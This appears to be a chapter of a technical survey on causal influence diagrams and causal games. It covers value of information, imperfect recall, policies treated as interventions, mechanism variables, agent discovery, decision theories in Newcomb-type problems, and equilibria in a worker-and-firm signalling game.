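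A remembered decision can be valuable when it carries information from elsewhere. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) illustrates this with the coin example, in which utility is 1 if B equals X. The agent can earn 1 if it sees the earlier decision A when making decision B, but only 0.5 otherwise. The 2022 theorem doesn't apply because this diagram is insoluble, and a more general criterion that Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published in 2020 doesn't settle the case either.

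Carey and his co-authors prove that every observation in a diagram, including a remembered decision, has positive value in some model if the whole diagram meets these conditions:

- Every decision has a directed path to the outcome.
- Every observation passes the single-decision d-separation test.
- For each observation Z of a decision, a new parent of that decision is d-connected to the outcome given the diagram's other decisions and observations, as well as any decision that these fully determine. If Z is itself a decision, the condition also leaves out whatever the agent observed only at Z.

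The last condition roughly means that Z can carry information that the agent can't get any other way. It partly replaces solubility, which the earlier proof relied on. The agent might still use some other decision to pass a hidden message, which would make Z unnecessary. The proof prevents this by making the hidden strings too long for a decision with few options to encode.

Carey and colleagues leave open whether Lee and Bareinboim's other conditions are also necessary, so no test is yet known to be complete for insoluble diagrams. For soluble diagrams with several decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues list response incentives and instrumental control incentives as future work.

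### Forgetting a choice and forgetting having chosen

Perfect recall can fail in different ways. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) call an agent forgetful if it forgets an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, and absent-minded if it doesn't know whether it has made the current decision before.

Their example of absent-mindedness is a well-known puzzle about a driver on a motorway with two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving on past both is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by, so the same rule has to serve at both. If the driver exits with probability p at each junction, the expected utility is

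4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²

The driver's expected utility is highest when the probability of exiting, p, is 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting gives 0 and never exiting gives 1, so the driver does best by choosing at random. Fox and colleagues prove that an agent who isn't absent-minded never needs to randomize, given fixed rules for any other agents. A merely forgetful driver, who knows which junction is which, would drive past the first exit and take the second for a utility of 4.

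In the diagram, an absent-minded agent has one rule node with arrows to two or more decisions. The earlier *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) instead uses one decision node for the rule and adds a node for each time the agent applies it. The definition of sufficient recall assumes that each rule governs only one decision. The absent-minded driver has only one rule, so a relevance graph with one node per rule would have no cycle between different rules and would not reveal the problem.

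*Conditional Recall* (2025), which uses game trees, cites a 1999 result by Klaus Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three independent properties: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have a clear meaning for them. The absent-minded driver lacks the last property. The paper also studies players whose actions can change what they later remember. A causal influence diagram has fixed information links, so a modeller would have to represent this indirectly, for example with a node that contains either the remembered value or a blank.

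### AI systems with limited memory or separate parts

These conditions are often easier to check for a machine than for a person. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that, when imperfect recall is relevant for an AI agent, designers know what the agent will and will not remember.

An agent that sees the full state of a Markov decision process has sufficient recall even if it forgets all earlier states and actions, because the current state blocks every path from its earlier rules to later rewards. This assumes the agent has a separate rule for each time step.

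The condition is harder to meet when something important is hidden from the agent. In the earlier example, an agent presses one of two buttons, sees whether the result is good, and presses a button again. Suppose it remembers the result but not which button it pressed. It can still earn the maximum of 1.5 by always starting with the left button, then pressing left after a success and right after a failure. But if it starts with the right button and keeps the same second rule, it earns only 0.5. If it picks the first button at random, the result is useless, and it earns 1 at best. The agent lacks sufficient recall because the best rule for each press depends on the rule for the other.

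An agent that writes notes for later use can have the same problem. If it sees X, writes a note A, and later chooses B from the note alone, it has the same diagram as the coin example. The agent has to write and read the notes in the same code. Notes in ordinary language may solve this in practice, because their meaning is already fixed, but the graph doesn't show that.

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their theorem to a case that may not meet the condition. At each step, an AI system observes only an action suggested by a human, and they conclude that these suggestions can be valuable. But if each state also influences the next, as it normally does in a Markov decision process, the system's first action affects later rewards through a state it never sees. The rules for its two actions then rely on each other, and the diagram is insoluble. The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion for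 such a diagram, but the conclusion is still correct, because a suggestion can be valuable in a model where only one of the actions matters.

Many AI systems use the same neural network at every step, so one policy governs many decisions. Fox and colleagues call an agent absent-minded if it has no memory and must follow the same policy at every step. Adding the step number to the network's input can help, because the network can then behave differently at each step.

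Fox and colleagues also describe teams whose members share a goal but can't communicate fully. Such a team resembles one forgetful agent, because each member may not know what the others saw or did. A system with separately trained parts is similar. If two parts face the payoffs of the first example and both begin by choosing 0, training them in turn can leave both at 0. Letting the second part see the first part's choice gives the system sufficient recall, but the second part still has to learn how to respond when the first chooses 1. If the first part never chooses 1 during training, the system may continue to earn 1, although the optimal policy in its diagram earns 2.

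## Policies as interventions on decision nodes

Choosing a policy has the same form as intervening in a causal model. Both replace the rule for one variable and leave the rules for all the others unchanged, so Pearl's methods for predicting the effects of interventions also work on diagrams with decisions. But the comparison does not determine whether an agent knows about other interventions when it chooses its policy.

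An example diagram has a chance node X, a decision node D and a utility node U. X is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at D without seeing X, and U is 1 if D equals X and 0 if it doesn't.

### Filling in the missing rule

Before the agent has a policy, the model contains rules for X and U but none for D, so most questions about interventions have no answer yet. For example, the expected utility under do(X = 0) is the probability that the agent chooses 0, which the model doesn't contain. Questions about variables that the decision can't affect do have answers, since X is 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does. Questions that also fix the decision have answers too. For example, U is 1 under do(X = 0, D = 0).

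A policy supplies the missing rule. Since the agent observes nothing, its rule is just a probability q of choosing 1. Its expected utility is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

and under do(X = 0) it is 1 − q. Every other question about interventions now has an answer as well, because the diagram has become an ordinary causal model.

Setting a policy at a decision node is similar to a soft intervention, which gives a new rule to a variable that already has one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "policy intervention" this way, for settings such as a hospital where physicians already treat patients by some rule of their own. The intervention replaces that rule with the policy and leaves every other equation unchanged. A decision node in a causal influence diagram has no earlier rule, so the policy adds one instead of replacing one.

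A policy is also more restricted than soft interventions in general. Hammond and colleagues let a soft intervention give a variable new parents, whereas a policy can use only the decision's existing parents and its private random input. In the example, the rule "copy X" would always earn 1, but it isn't a policy because no information link runs from X to D. Adding that link would change the decision problem.

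The hard intervention do(D = 1) is a constant rule that returns 1 whatever the values of D's parents. Always choosing 1 is the agent's best policy in this example, but in the calorie diagram a constant rule does worse than one that follows the step count.

### The order of policy and intervention

The order in which an analyst adds a policy and intervenes on another node makes no difference. Everitt and colleagues use this fact in their 2021 proof about the value of control, which is what an agent could gain by choosing the rule for a variable X as well as its own policy. Let F be the set of structural functions before the agent has a policy π, and let g be a new function for X. Then

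(F ∪ {π}) with g in place of f_X = (F with g in place of f_X) ∪ {π}

The two sides are equal because π and g are rules for different nodes. In the example, if π is "always choose 1" and g sets X to 0, applying them in either order gives a model with X = 0, D = 1 and U = 0.

The proof requires both orders of adding the policy and changing X. Everitt and colleagues define the utility after an intervention by adding the policy first and then changing X. If they change X first, D still has no rule, so the modified model is itself a decision problem. They can then use a lemma to show that some optimal policy ignores every information link that d-separation shows to be useless. Once those links are removed, a new rule for X can raise the best achievable utility only if a directed path still leads from X to a utility node.

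If two rules apply to the same node, the order in which they are applied matters, because the later one replaces the earlier one. For example, if the agent adopts "always choose 1" at D and an outsider then forces D to be 0, D is 0.

### What the agent knows when it chooses

The equation holds for any given policy, but an intervention on X may change which policy is best. The agent in the example normally chooses 1 and expects 0.9. If someone then sets X to 0 without its knowledge, it still chooses 1 and earns 0. An agent that knew beforehand would choose 0 and earn 1.

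Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions. A post-policy intervention takes place after the agent has selected its policy, so the policy stays the same. A pre-policy intervention takes place before, and the agent knows about it and can adapt. If M is the original model and M_g is the model with the new rule for X, both cases use the same formula with a different policy:

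- post-policy: E_π[U] in M_g, where π is optimal in M;
- pre-policy: E_π[U] in M_g, where π is optimal in M_g.

For one agent that optimises perfectly, the second number can never be lower than the first. The two are often equal, because knowing about a change is useful only if it changes the best choice:

| New rule for X | Expected utility, post-policy | Expected utility, pre-policy |
|---|---|---|
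| Always 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Knowing about an intervention is different from observing the variable. In the last row, an agent that knows about the new rule still can't see X on any particular occasion. An agent with an information link from X could copy X and earn 1 in every row without knowing that anyone had intervened.

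*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference between pre-policy and post-policy interventions with a mouse that plays the same game many times and learns only from earlier rounds. A change that applies in every round is pre-policy, because the mouse can adapt to it. A change in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, is post-policy. For a machine learning system, changes to the training environment are pre-policy, and changes made after developers freeze its parameters are post-policy.

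The 2021 incentive definitions include both pre-policy and post-policy quantities, although Everitt and colleagues don't use these terms. Value of control is pre-policy because the agent chooses its policy together with the new rule for X. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives are post-policy because they hold fixed a policy that is optimal in the original model while something else changes. A response incentive therefore describes how a fixed policy responds to a change in its inputs, not what the agent would have learned to do if the change had been there from the start.

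An agent may also know about some interventions and not others. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, model this by applying interventions in stages. At each stage, the agents that will learn nothing further choose their policies, which then stay fixed during the remaining interventions. Knowing about only some interventions can leave an agent worse off than knowing about none. If the agent in the example learns that X is now 1 with probability only 0.2, it chooses 0, and it earns 0 if someone then secretly sets X to 1. An agent that knew about neither change would have chosen 1 and earned 1.

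The same method can represent a false belief, which an ordinary causal influence diagram has no separate element for. The analyst applies an intervention, lets the agent choose, and then undoes the intervention. For example, an agent that wrongly believes X is always 0 chooses 0 and earns 0.1 on average. Mishra and colleagues use this method to model a prisoner deceived about the length of a sentence.

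They also prove that every intervention in their framework is a combination of four basic operations: changing the rule for an existing node, changing the process that selects the rule, adding a node, and removing a node. The first two differ because an agent's rule is itself chosen, and an ordinary causal influence diagram doesn't show that choice.

### Mechanism variables

Hammond and colleagues trace the solution to Dawid's 2002 "extended influence diagram", in which every node has an extra parent representing its rule. Dawid's work also includes a simpler device, the regime indicator. Like Heckerman and Shachter's set decisions, it points only to the node it governs and has a setting for doing nothing, called "idle". According to *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), if some interventions make that node depend on extra variables, the diagram includes its parents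 from all the regimes.

An intervention indicator has no probability distribution of its own. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) treats it as a decision or a parameter, so every probability in the diagram is conditional on its value. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) allows the indicator's settings to be rules as well as fixed values for the node. These rules can respond to earlier observations or choose at random. A decision node in a causal influence diagram is then a variable whose indicator has no idle setting, the setting that would leave the variable free of intervention.

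An indicator for tampering with the step count distinguishes the calorie diagram from its reversed version, just as a set decision does. But Dawid (2024) warns in *What Is a Causal Graph?* that an indicator on one variable doesn't settle the direction of every arrow. If B causes A and someone can intervene only on A, the diagrams with B → C and C → B still represent the same independences. To match a fully causal graph, the diagram needs an indicator for every node.

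A mechanism variable specifies more than an indicator because its value is the whole rule for its node. Hammond and colleagues write Θ_X for the mechanism variable of a non-decision node X and Π_D for that of a decision D. In the example, the value of Θ_X is "1 with probability 0.9" and the value of Π_D is "always choose 1". The original nodes are called "object-level" variables.

Hammond and colleagues also add arrows between mechanism variables, which Dawid's diagram doesn't have. An agent chooses its rule in view of how the rest of the system works, so arrows run from Θ_X and Θ_U to Π_D. The result is a mechanised graph. The agent's rule is to choose 1 if the probability that X is 1 exceeds one half, and 0 if it is below one half. At exactly one half, every rule is optimal. To allow for such ties, they describe the choice with a "rationality relation", which can link one state of the other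 mechanisms to several possible rules. The relation can also describe an imperfect optimiser, for example by allowing any rule whose expected utility is within a small margin of the best.

A single mechanised graph can represent both pre-policy and post-policy interventions. Setting X to 0 is an object-level intervention. No path leads from X to D, so the agent still chooses 1, as in the post-policy case. Setting Θ_X to "always 0" changes X, but it also changes Π_D and through it D, so the agent now chooses 0, as in the pre-policy case. The arrow from Θ_X to Π_D isn't an information link, because the agent still doesn't see the value of X.

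An analyst can find out which of these arrows a graph needs by extending the test for strategic relevance to the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. The path Θ_X → X → U is open when only D is known, so Π_D needs an arrow from Θ_X. If the agent could see X, knowing X would block that path, and the arrow would disappear because copying X would be the best rule whatever the distribution of X.

This last result requires the agent's rule to be optimal in every decision context. If the rule only has to be best on average, the arrow stays. For instance, when X is always 1, "always choose 1" is as good as "copy X", but the first rule stops being optimal once X can be 0. Hammond and colleagues give a second test that adds these arrows by checking whether a mechanism affects what the agent observes.

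The usual assumption is that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Arrows between mechanism variables are a deliberate departure from this assumption, because an agent's decision rule changes when the agent learns that the world works differently.

### When the two kinds of intervention agree

Dawid represented a soft intervention on a node as a hard intervention on its mechanism variable. The two are always equivalent in the extended influence diagram, where no arrows connect the mechanism variables. Hammond and colleagues write that the two are also "essentially equivalent" with a single agent that has sufficient recall, but can have very different effects when several agents adapt to each other.

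The claim about a single agent needs a qualification. The agent in the example has sufficient recall because it makes only one decision. Yet setting Θ_X to "always 0" gives a utility of 1, while replacing the rule for X with the same constant after the agent has chosen gives 0. The two interventions are equivalent if the analyst holds the policy fixed or if the agent has no reason to change it. For example, both give 1 if there is an information link from X to D and D follows the rule "copy X".

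Sufficient recall makes the effect of a mechanism intervention easier to determine. In the previous section's example of two decisions, each made without observing the other, the rationality relations hold whether both rules choose 0 or both choose 1, so they alone don't determine how the agent will adapt to a change. With sufficient recall, the analyst can solve the changed diagram backwards from the last decision.

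### Finding the agents in a system

An analyst who draws a causal influence diagram has to decide which nodes are decisions. The 2019 paper gave no procedure for this, but Kenton and colleagues propose one. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any designed plug, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

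Their main example is the mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four.

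Kenton and colleagues use such reactions to recover the diagram from experiments, in which they can set both the object-level variables and the mechanism variables:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed and change the first. If the second changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. Give W's children rules that don't depend on their parents, and check whether V's rule still responds to W's mechanism. If it does, W matters for its own sake and not just for its effects.
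3. Give V's children rules that don't depend on their parents. If V's rule then stops responding, it was responding because of what V can bring about.
4. If an arrow passes both tests, label W a utility node and V a decision node. All remaining nodes are chance nodes.

Finally, decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Getting the cheese has no children, so the arrow from its mechanism to the mouse's decision rule passes the first test. The arrow also passes the second test, because a mouse whose choice doesn't affect its position has no reason to react when the cheese moves. Getting the cheese is therefore a utility node and the choice is a decision node. The arrow from the mechanism for position fails the first test, because the mouse stops adapting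 to the ice if its position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. Position is therefore a chance node.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and its decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent chooses optimally in every decision context.
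- An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decision nodes have mechanisms that respond in the way the two tests detect.
- The experimenters can make any node an arbitrary deterministic function of its parents.

The last assumption also lets the experimenters find information links by imposing a decision rule that depends on everything the agent observes. Each link then shows up as an ordinary causal arrow.

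The assumption of optimal choice is the most demanding, because it requires an agent to learn about every change and respond perfectly. If the agent merely adapts to some of the changes, the procedure can still find a decision node, but it may also mislabel other nodes as decisions. Measuring a decision rule takes many rounds of play after the agent has finished learning, and measuring it exactly takes infinitely many. Such experiments are most practical in software simulations, where they take few resources.

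The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat won't change its behaviour if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so by this criterion it isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, which no longer adapts. The decision node in a causal influence diagram of such a system therefore represents training and the resulting policy together.

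*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure's result can depend on how the modeller draws the graph. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent when some variables are labelled "mechanism", but not in essentially the same causal model without that label. The paper also criticises the procedure for assuming that some variables represent utilities and for treating agency as all or nothing. It instead proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that works on an ordinary causal Bayesian network.

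Repeated play partly resolves the objection about labels by giving the distinction a physical meaning. Mechanism interventions last long enough for the mouse to learn about them, unlike object-level ones. But a modeller still has to choose a timescale, and a fast-learning system may adapt to changes that would be post-policy for a slower one.

### Predictors that respond to the policy

In a causal influence diagram, a policy can affect the rest of the world only through the decisions it produces. That assumption fails if someone can predict the policy and act on the prediction before the decision is made. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or the opaque box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor that is right 99% of the time put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box,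 and otherwise left it empty.

The prediction comes before the decision, so a causal diagram can't have an arrow from the decision to the prediction. If the prediction is a chance node, the opaque box is full with some fixed probability, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The optimal policy is to take both. But an agent known to follow this policy will almost always find the opaque box empty, and expects only $11,000:

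0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent with the policy of taking only the opaque box expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the mechanism of the decision to the mechanism of the prediction. Hammond and colleagues' definition allows arrows between mechanism variables only if they lead into a decision rule, so it excludes this one. The arrow distinguishes two interventions that an ordinary diagram treats as the same. The intervention do(D = d) changes what the agent does on this occasion but not the prediction, which favours taking both boxes. An intervention on the decision rule Π_D also changes the prediction, which favours taking one box.

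A modeller can still draw this as a causal influence diagram by making the choice of policy the decision node. The act of taking the boxes becomes a chance node, and arrows run from the policy to both the act and the prediction. The diagram has no cycle and correctly gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both. The optimal policy is therefore to take one box, so whether a diagram forecasts one box or two depends on what the modeller treats as the decision.

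MacDermott and colleagues use the same distinction to classify theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence and compares E[U | D = d], while causal decision theory compares E[U | do(D = d)]. Both also condition on what the agent has observed. An "updateless" theory evaluates whole decision rules without conditioning on the agent's observations, so the updateless causal version compares E[U | do(Π_D = π)]. The 2019 formula for the value of a policy also ranks whole rules before any observation. In an ordinary diagram, ranking rules before observation doesn't change which choices are best, because the policy can't change the probabilities of the decision contexts and the best rule picks the best option in each one.

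The difference appears when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take that box alone upon seeing it full. An agent that sees $1 million in the second box gains $1,000 by taking both. But an agent that would take both rarely sees a full box, and again expects $11,000. An agent that would take only the full box expects $990,010, which includes the small chance that the second box is empty and it takes the $1,000 instead.

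This version of the problem also shows why a prediction should depend on the decision rule and not on the decision. If the predictor forecast the agent's actual choice and then showed the agent the result, the agent could make every prediction wrong by taking one box when the second was empty and both when it was full. In a graph, the decision and the prediction would influence each other, which is a cycle. An arrow from the decision rule to the prediction avoids the cycle, because the agent's observation affects its choice but not its rule.

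In a third problem, two agents with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Whether an agent should cooperate depends on what an intervention on its policy changes. If the intervention changes only that agent's compiled program, the other agent is unaffected, and defecting is better. If it changes what the shared source code compiles to, both agents change, and cooperating is better. Functional decision theory uses this second, "logical" notion of cause.

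| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, using observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

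MacDermott and colleagues think AI systems may meet such situations more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect the systems' code. A diagram can use ordinary causal arrows to represent a predictor that reads an agent's policy, and experimenters could test those arrows by assigning decision rules to agents at random. They have no comparable test for logical causes. Nobody has worked out, even in principle, how to find by experiment the probabilities in a world where the same source code compiled to a different policy, though such a world is easy to imagine.

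## Causal games: several agents in one causal diagram

A causal influence diagram has one agent, so a modeller has to represent anyone else with chance nodes that follow fixed rules. This works only if the others don't adapt. If a firm learns that job applicants have changed their behaviour, it may change whom it hires, and the applicants may then change again. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues extended the definition to such situations with causal games, in which each agent has its own decision and utility nodes in a shared diagram whose arrows are causal.

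### Multi-agent influence diagrams

The graph comes from Koller and Milch, who introduced the multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. In their first example, Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view. She can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

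A MAID is an influence diagram in which each decision node and utility node belongs to one of several agents. Utility nodes are deterministic functions of their parents and have no children. In the example, Alice decides whether to poison the tree and whether to build the patio, and Bob decides whether to call the doctor. The tree's sickness and its death are chance nodes.

As with one agent, a decision rule turns a decision node into a chance node. Once Bob has a rule, Alice faces an ordinary influence diagram. Once every decision has a rule, the MAID is a Bayesian network. Mishra and colleagues define each agent's expected utility in this network as the expected sum of its own utility nodes. The agents' policies are a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

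According to *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), an influence diagram models only one side's decisions, whereas the extra decision nodes in a MAID also model an adversary's choice strategically. The analyst then works out the adversary's behaviour from its goals instead of having to supply probabilities for it.

Economists more often draw a game as a tree, with a branch for every possible course of play. Koller and Milch show how to convert a MAID into a tree that branches only on decisions and on variables that some agent observes before deciding. Before the last decision, nobody observes whether Bob's tree dies, so the game tree has no branch for it and includes its effect only in the average payoffs at the ends of the branches. The game tree has the same equilibria as the MAID, but an analyst can't use it to ask what would happen if someone kept Bob's tree alive.

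A MAID can be exponentially smaller than its game tree, as in Koller and Milch's game of landowners along a road. But when some decisions arise only after certain moves, a straightforward MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree.

### From MAIDs to causal games

Koller and Milch's definition requires the arrows between chance nodes to represent only probabilistic dependence. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) therefore gives them too much credit when it describes their work as the first synthesis of Pearl's causal models and game theory.

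As in the calorie diagram, reversing an arrow between two chance nodes can leave every equilibrium unchanged and still give wrong predictions about interventions.

Hammond and colleagues close this gap with two definitions. A causal game is a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network under any decision rules the agents adopt. A structural causal game also has an exogenous variable for each node, and it becomes a structural causal model under any deterministic decision rules.

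Both definitions cover every possible set of decision rules, not just the equilibria, because an analyst may want to know what happens when an agent changes its policy or someone imposes a foolish one. Covering every set also means that no chance node's rule can depend directly on an agent's policy, unlike the predictor's rule in Newcomb's problem. The structural definition refers to deterministic rules because all randomness in a structural causal model, including the agents', comes from the exogenous variables.

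The two definitions complete a grid that has Pearl's three levels on one side and the number of agents on the other:

| Level | No agents | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | MAID |
| Intervention | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| Counterfactual | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

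Moving down a column adds causal assumptions, and moving left along a row fills in decision rules. A causal influence diagram with probabilities is therefore a causal game with one agent. A larger game also reduces to such a diagram when the analyst fixes the policies of all agents but one. Hammond and colleagues recommend a causal game over a structural one when the analyst doesn't need counterfactuals or the effects along particular paths, because a causal game requires less knowledge of how each variable works.

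### The job market and its equilibria

Hammond and colleagues' main example is about a worker and a firm. The worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. The firm sees whether the worker went, but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. In the diagram, information links run from temperament to the worker's decision and from the worker's decision to the firm's, but not from temperament to the firm's decision.

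A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and it doesn't change their temperament. The firm gains twice as much from hiring a hard worker as it loses from hiring a lazy one, compared with rejecting the applicant. So it wants to hire anyone whose probability of being hard-working is above one third, and is indifferent at exactly one third.

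The game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard worker goes to university | Never | With probability 1/2 | Always |
| Lazy worker goes to university | Never | Never | Always |
| Firm hires a graduate | With any probability | Always | Always |
| Firm hires a non-graduate | Always | With probability 4/5 | With any probability up to 3/5 |
| Worker's expected utility | 5 | 4 | 7/2 |

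In the first equilibrium, nobody goes to university, so half of the non-graduates are hard-working, and the firm hires every non-graduate. This is the best possible result for the worker. The firm never meets a graduate, so its payoff doesn't depend on how it would treat one.

In the second equilibrium, every graduate is hard-working. The non-graduates are all the lazy workers and half of the hard-working ones, so one third of non-graduates are hard-working and the firm is indifferent about hiring them. A hard-working worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university and 5 × 4/5 = 4 by not going, so is also indifferent. A lazy worker would get only 3 by going.

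The probability has to be 4/5 because hard workers would not be willing to choose at random at any other value. The firm itself would do equally well with any probability, given what the workers do.

In the third equilibrium, everyone goes to university, and the average cost is 3/2. A lazy worker gets 3 by going, so the firm must hire non-graduates with probability at most 3/5, or lazy workers would do better by not going.

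### One answer per equilibrium

In the job market, each agent's rationality relation returns the set of its best responses to the other's decision rule. If each agent's rule is in its set of best responses, Hammond and colleagues call the policies a "rational outcome". Each agent makes only one decision here, so the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

In an ordinary causal model, each variable has a single rule, so a question about probabilities has one answer. In a causal game, the worker's best rule depends on the firm's and vice versa, and there can be several pairs in which each rule is best given the other. The answer is therefore a set, with one entry for each rational outcome.

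An alternative is to specify how the players reach a particular equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues contrast their approach with "settable systems", an earlier framework that explicitly includes the algorithms agents use to choose actions and select one equilibrium from many. This gives more definite answers, but the modeller has to know those algorithms. A modeller who knows only that the agents respond well to each other can't justify narrowing the set of equilibria.

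A set of answers can still be enough to settle a question. Suppose an outsider forces the worker to attend university after both sides have chosen their policies. The firm's hiring system doesn't take this post-policy intervention into account, so its rule stays the same. The worker's average cost is 3/2, and their gain depends on how the firm treats graduates.

In the second and third equilibria, the firm hires every graduate, so the worker's expected utility is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. In the first, the firm hires graduates with some unspecified probability r, and the worker gets

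5r − 3/2

which can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. The complete answer is this whole range. Hammond and colleagues print only its two ends, −3/2 and 7/2, in both the preprint and the journal article. These would be the only values if the firm had to treat graduates in a fixed way, but the first equilibrium also allows every probability in between.

The range is wide, but the intervention doesn't help the worker in any equilibrium. It lowers the worker's expected utility from 5 to at most 7/2 in the first equilibrium and from 4 to 7/2 in the second, and changes nothing in the third. Hammond and colleagues propose asking this kind of question, about whether something is true in every equilibrium.

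Forcing the worker to go also differs from learning that they went. Learning that they went rules out the first equilibrium, in which no worker goes. In the second, a graduate must be hard-working and has a utility of 4. In the third, attendance is no evidence of whether the worker is hard-working, and the expected utility is 7/2.

### A lottery that the firm knows about

Now suppose that a public lottery assigns university places with probability 1/2, regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this before it chooses its hiring rule. This is a pre-policy intervention on the worker's decision rule. Half of the graduates and half of the non-graduates are now hard-working, so the firm hires everyone. The worker's expected utility is

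5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4

The firm has only one best response, so the answer is a single number. The published figure is correct in this case. The lottery is better for the worker than the second or third equilibrium but worse than the first, in which nobody pays for university.

If the firm didn't know about the lottery, it would keep the hiring rule it had:

| Equilibrium before the lottery | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
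|---|---|---|
| First | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |
| Second | 15/4 | 17/4 |
| Third | 7/4 to 13/4 | 17/4 |

The worker does not choose university by lottery in any equilibrium of the original game, so treating the lottery as an observation about that game leaves no rational outcomes. Treating it as an intervention instead replaces the worker's rationality relation with the lottery and lets the firm respond to it.

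The lottery can only help the worker if the firm knows about it, but other schemes leave the worker worse off if the firm knows. For a single perfect optimiser, knowing about a change before choosing a policy is never a disadvantage, but in a game the other agents can use that knowledge too. Suppose a scheme sends only lazy workers to university, and the firm had planned to hire everyone. If the firm doesn't know about the scheme, the worker's expected utility is 5 − 1/2 × 2 = 4. If the firm knows, it rejects all graduates, and the worker's expected utility falls to 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × (−2) = 3/2.

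An agent's incentives can also depend on which equilibrium is played, even when the graph, probabilities and payoffs stay the same. A path runs from the worker's decision through the firm's decision to the worker's utility, so the graph permits an instrumental control incentive on hiring. In one equilibrium, everyone stays away from university and the firm would hire graduates and non-graduates alike. The worker then has no such incentive, because their decision doesn't affect the firm's. In another, everyone goes to university because the firm would reject non-graduates, so the worker does have the incentive.

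### When an equilibrium exists

An agent with a behavioural policy randomises separately at each decision, while an agent with a mixed policy randomises once, at the start, to select a deterministic rule for every decision. Causal games use behavioural policies because these consist of ordinary decision rules. If every agent in a causal game has sufficient recall, the game has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies.

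Without sufficient recall, a game may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, which randomise independently at each decision. Suppose one agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and can't see its first choice when it makes the second. A rival, who sees neither choice, also chooses 0 or 1. The agent wins if its two choices match each other and differ from the rival's. Otherwise the rival wins.

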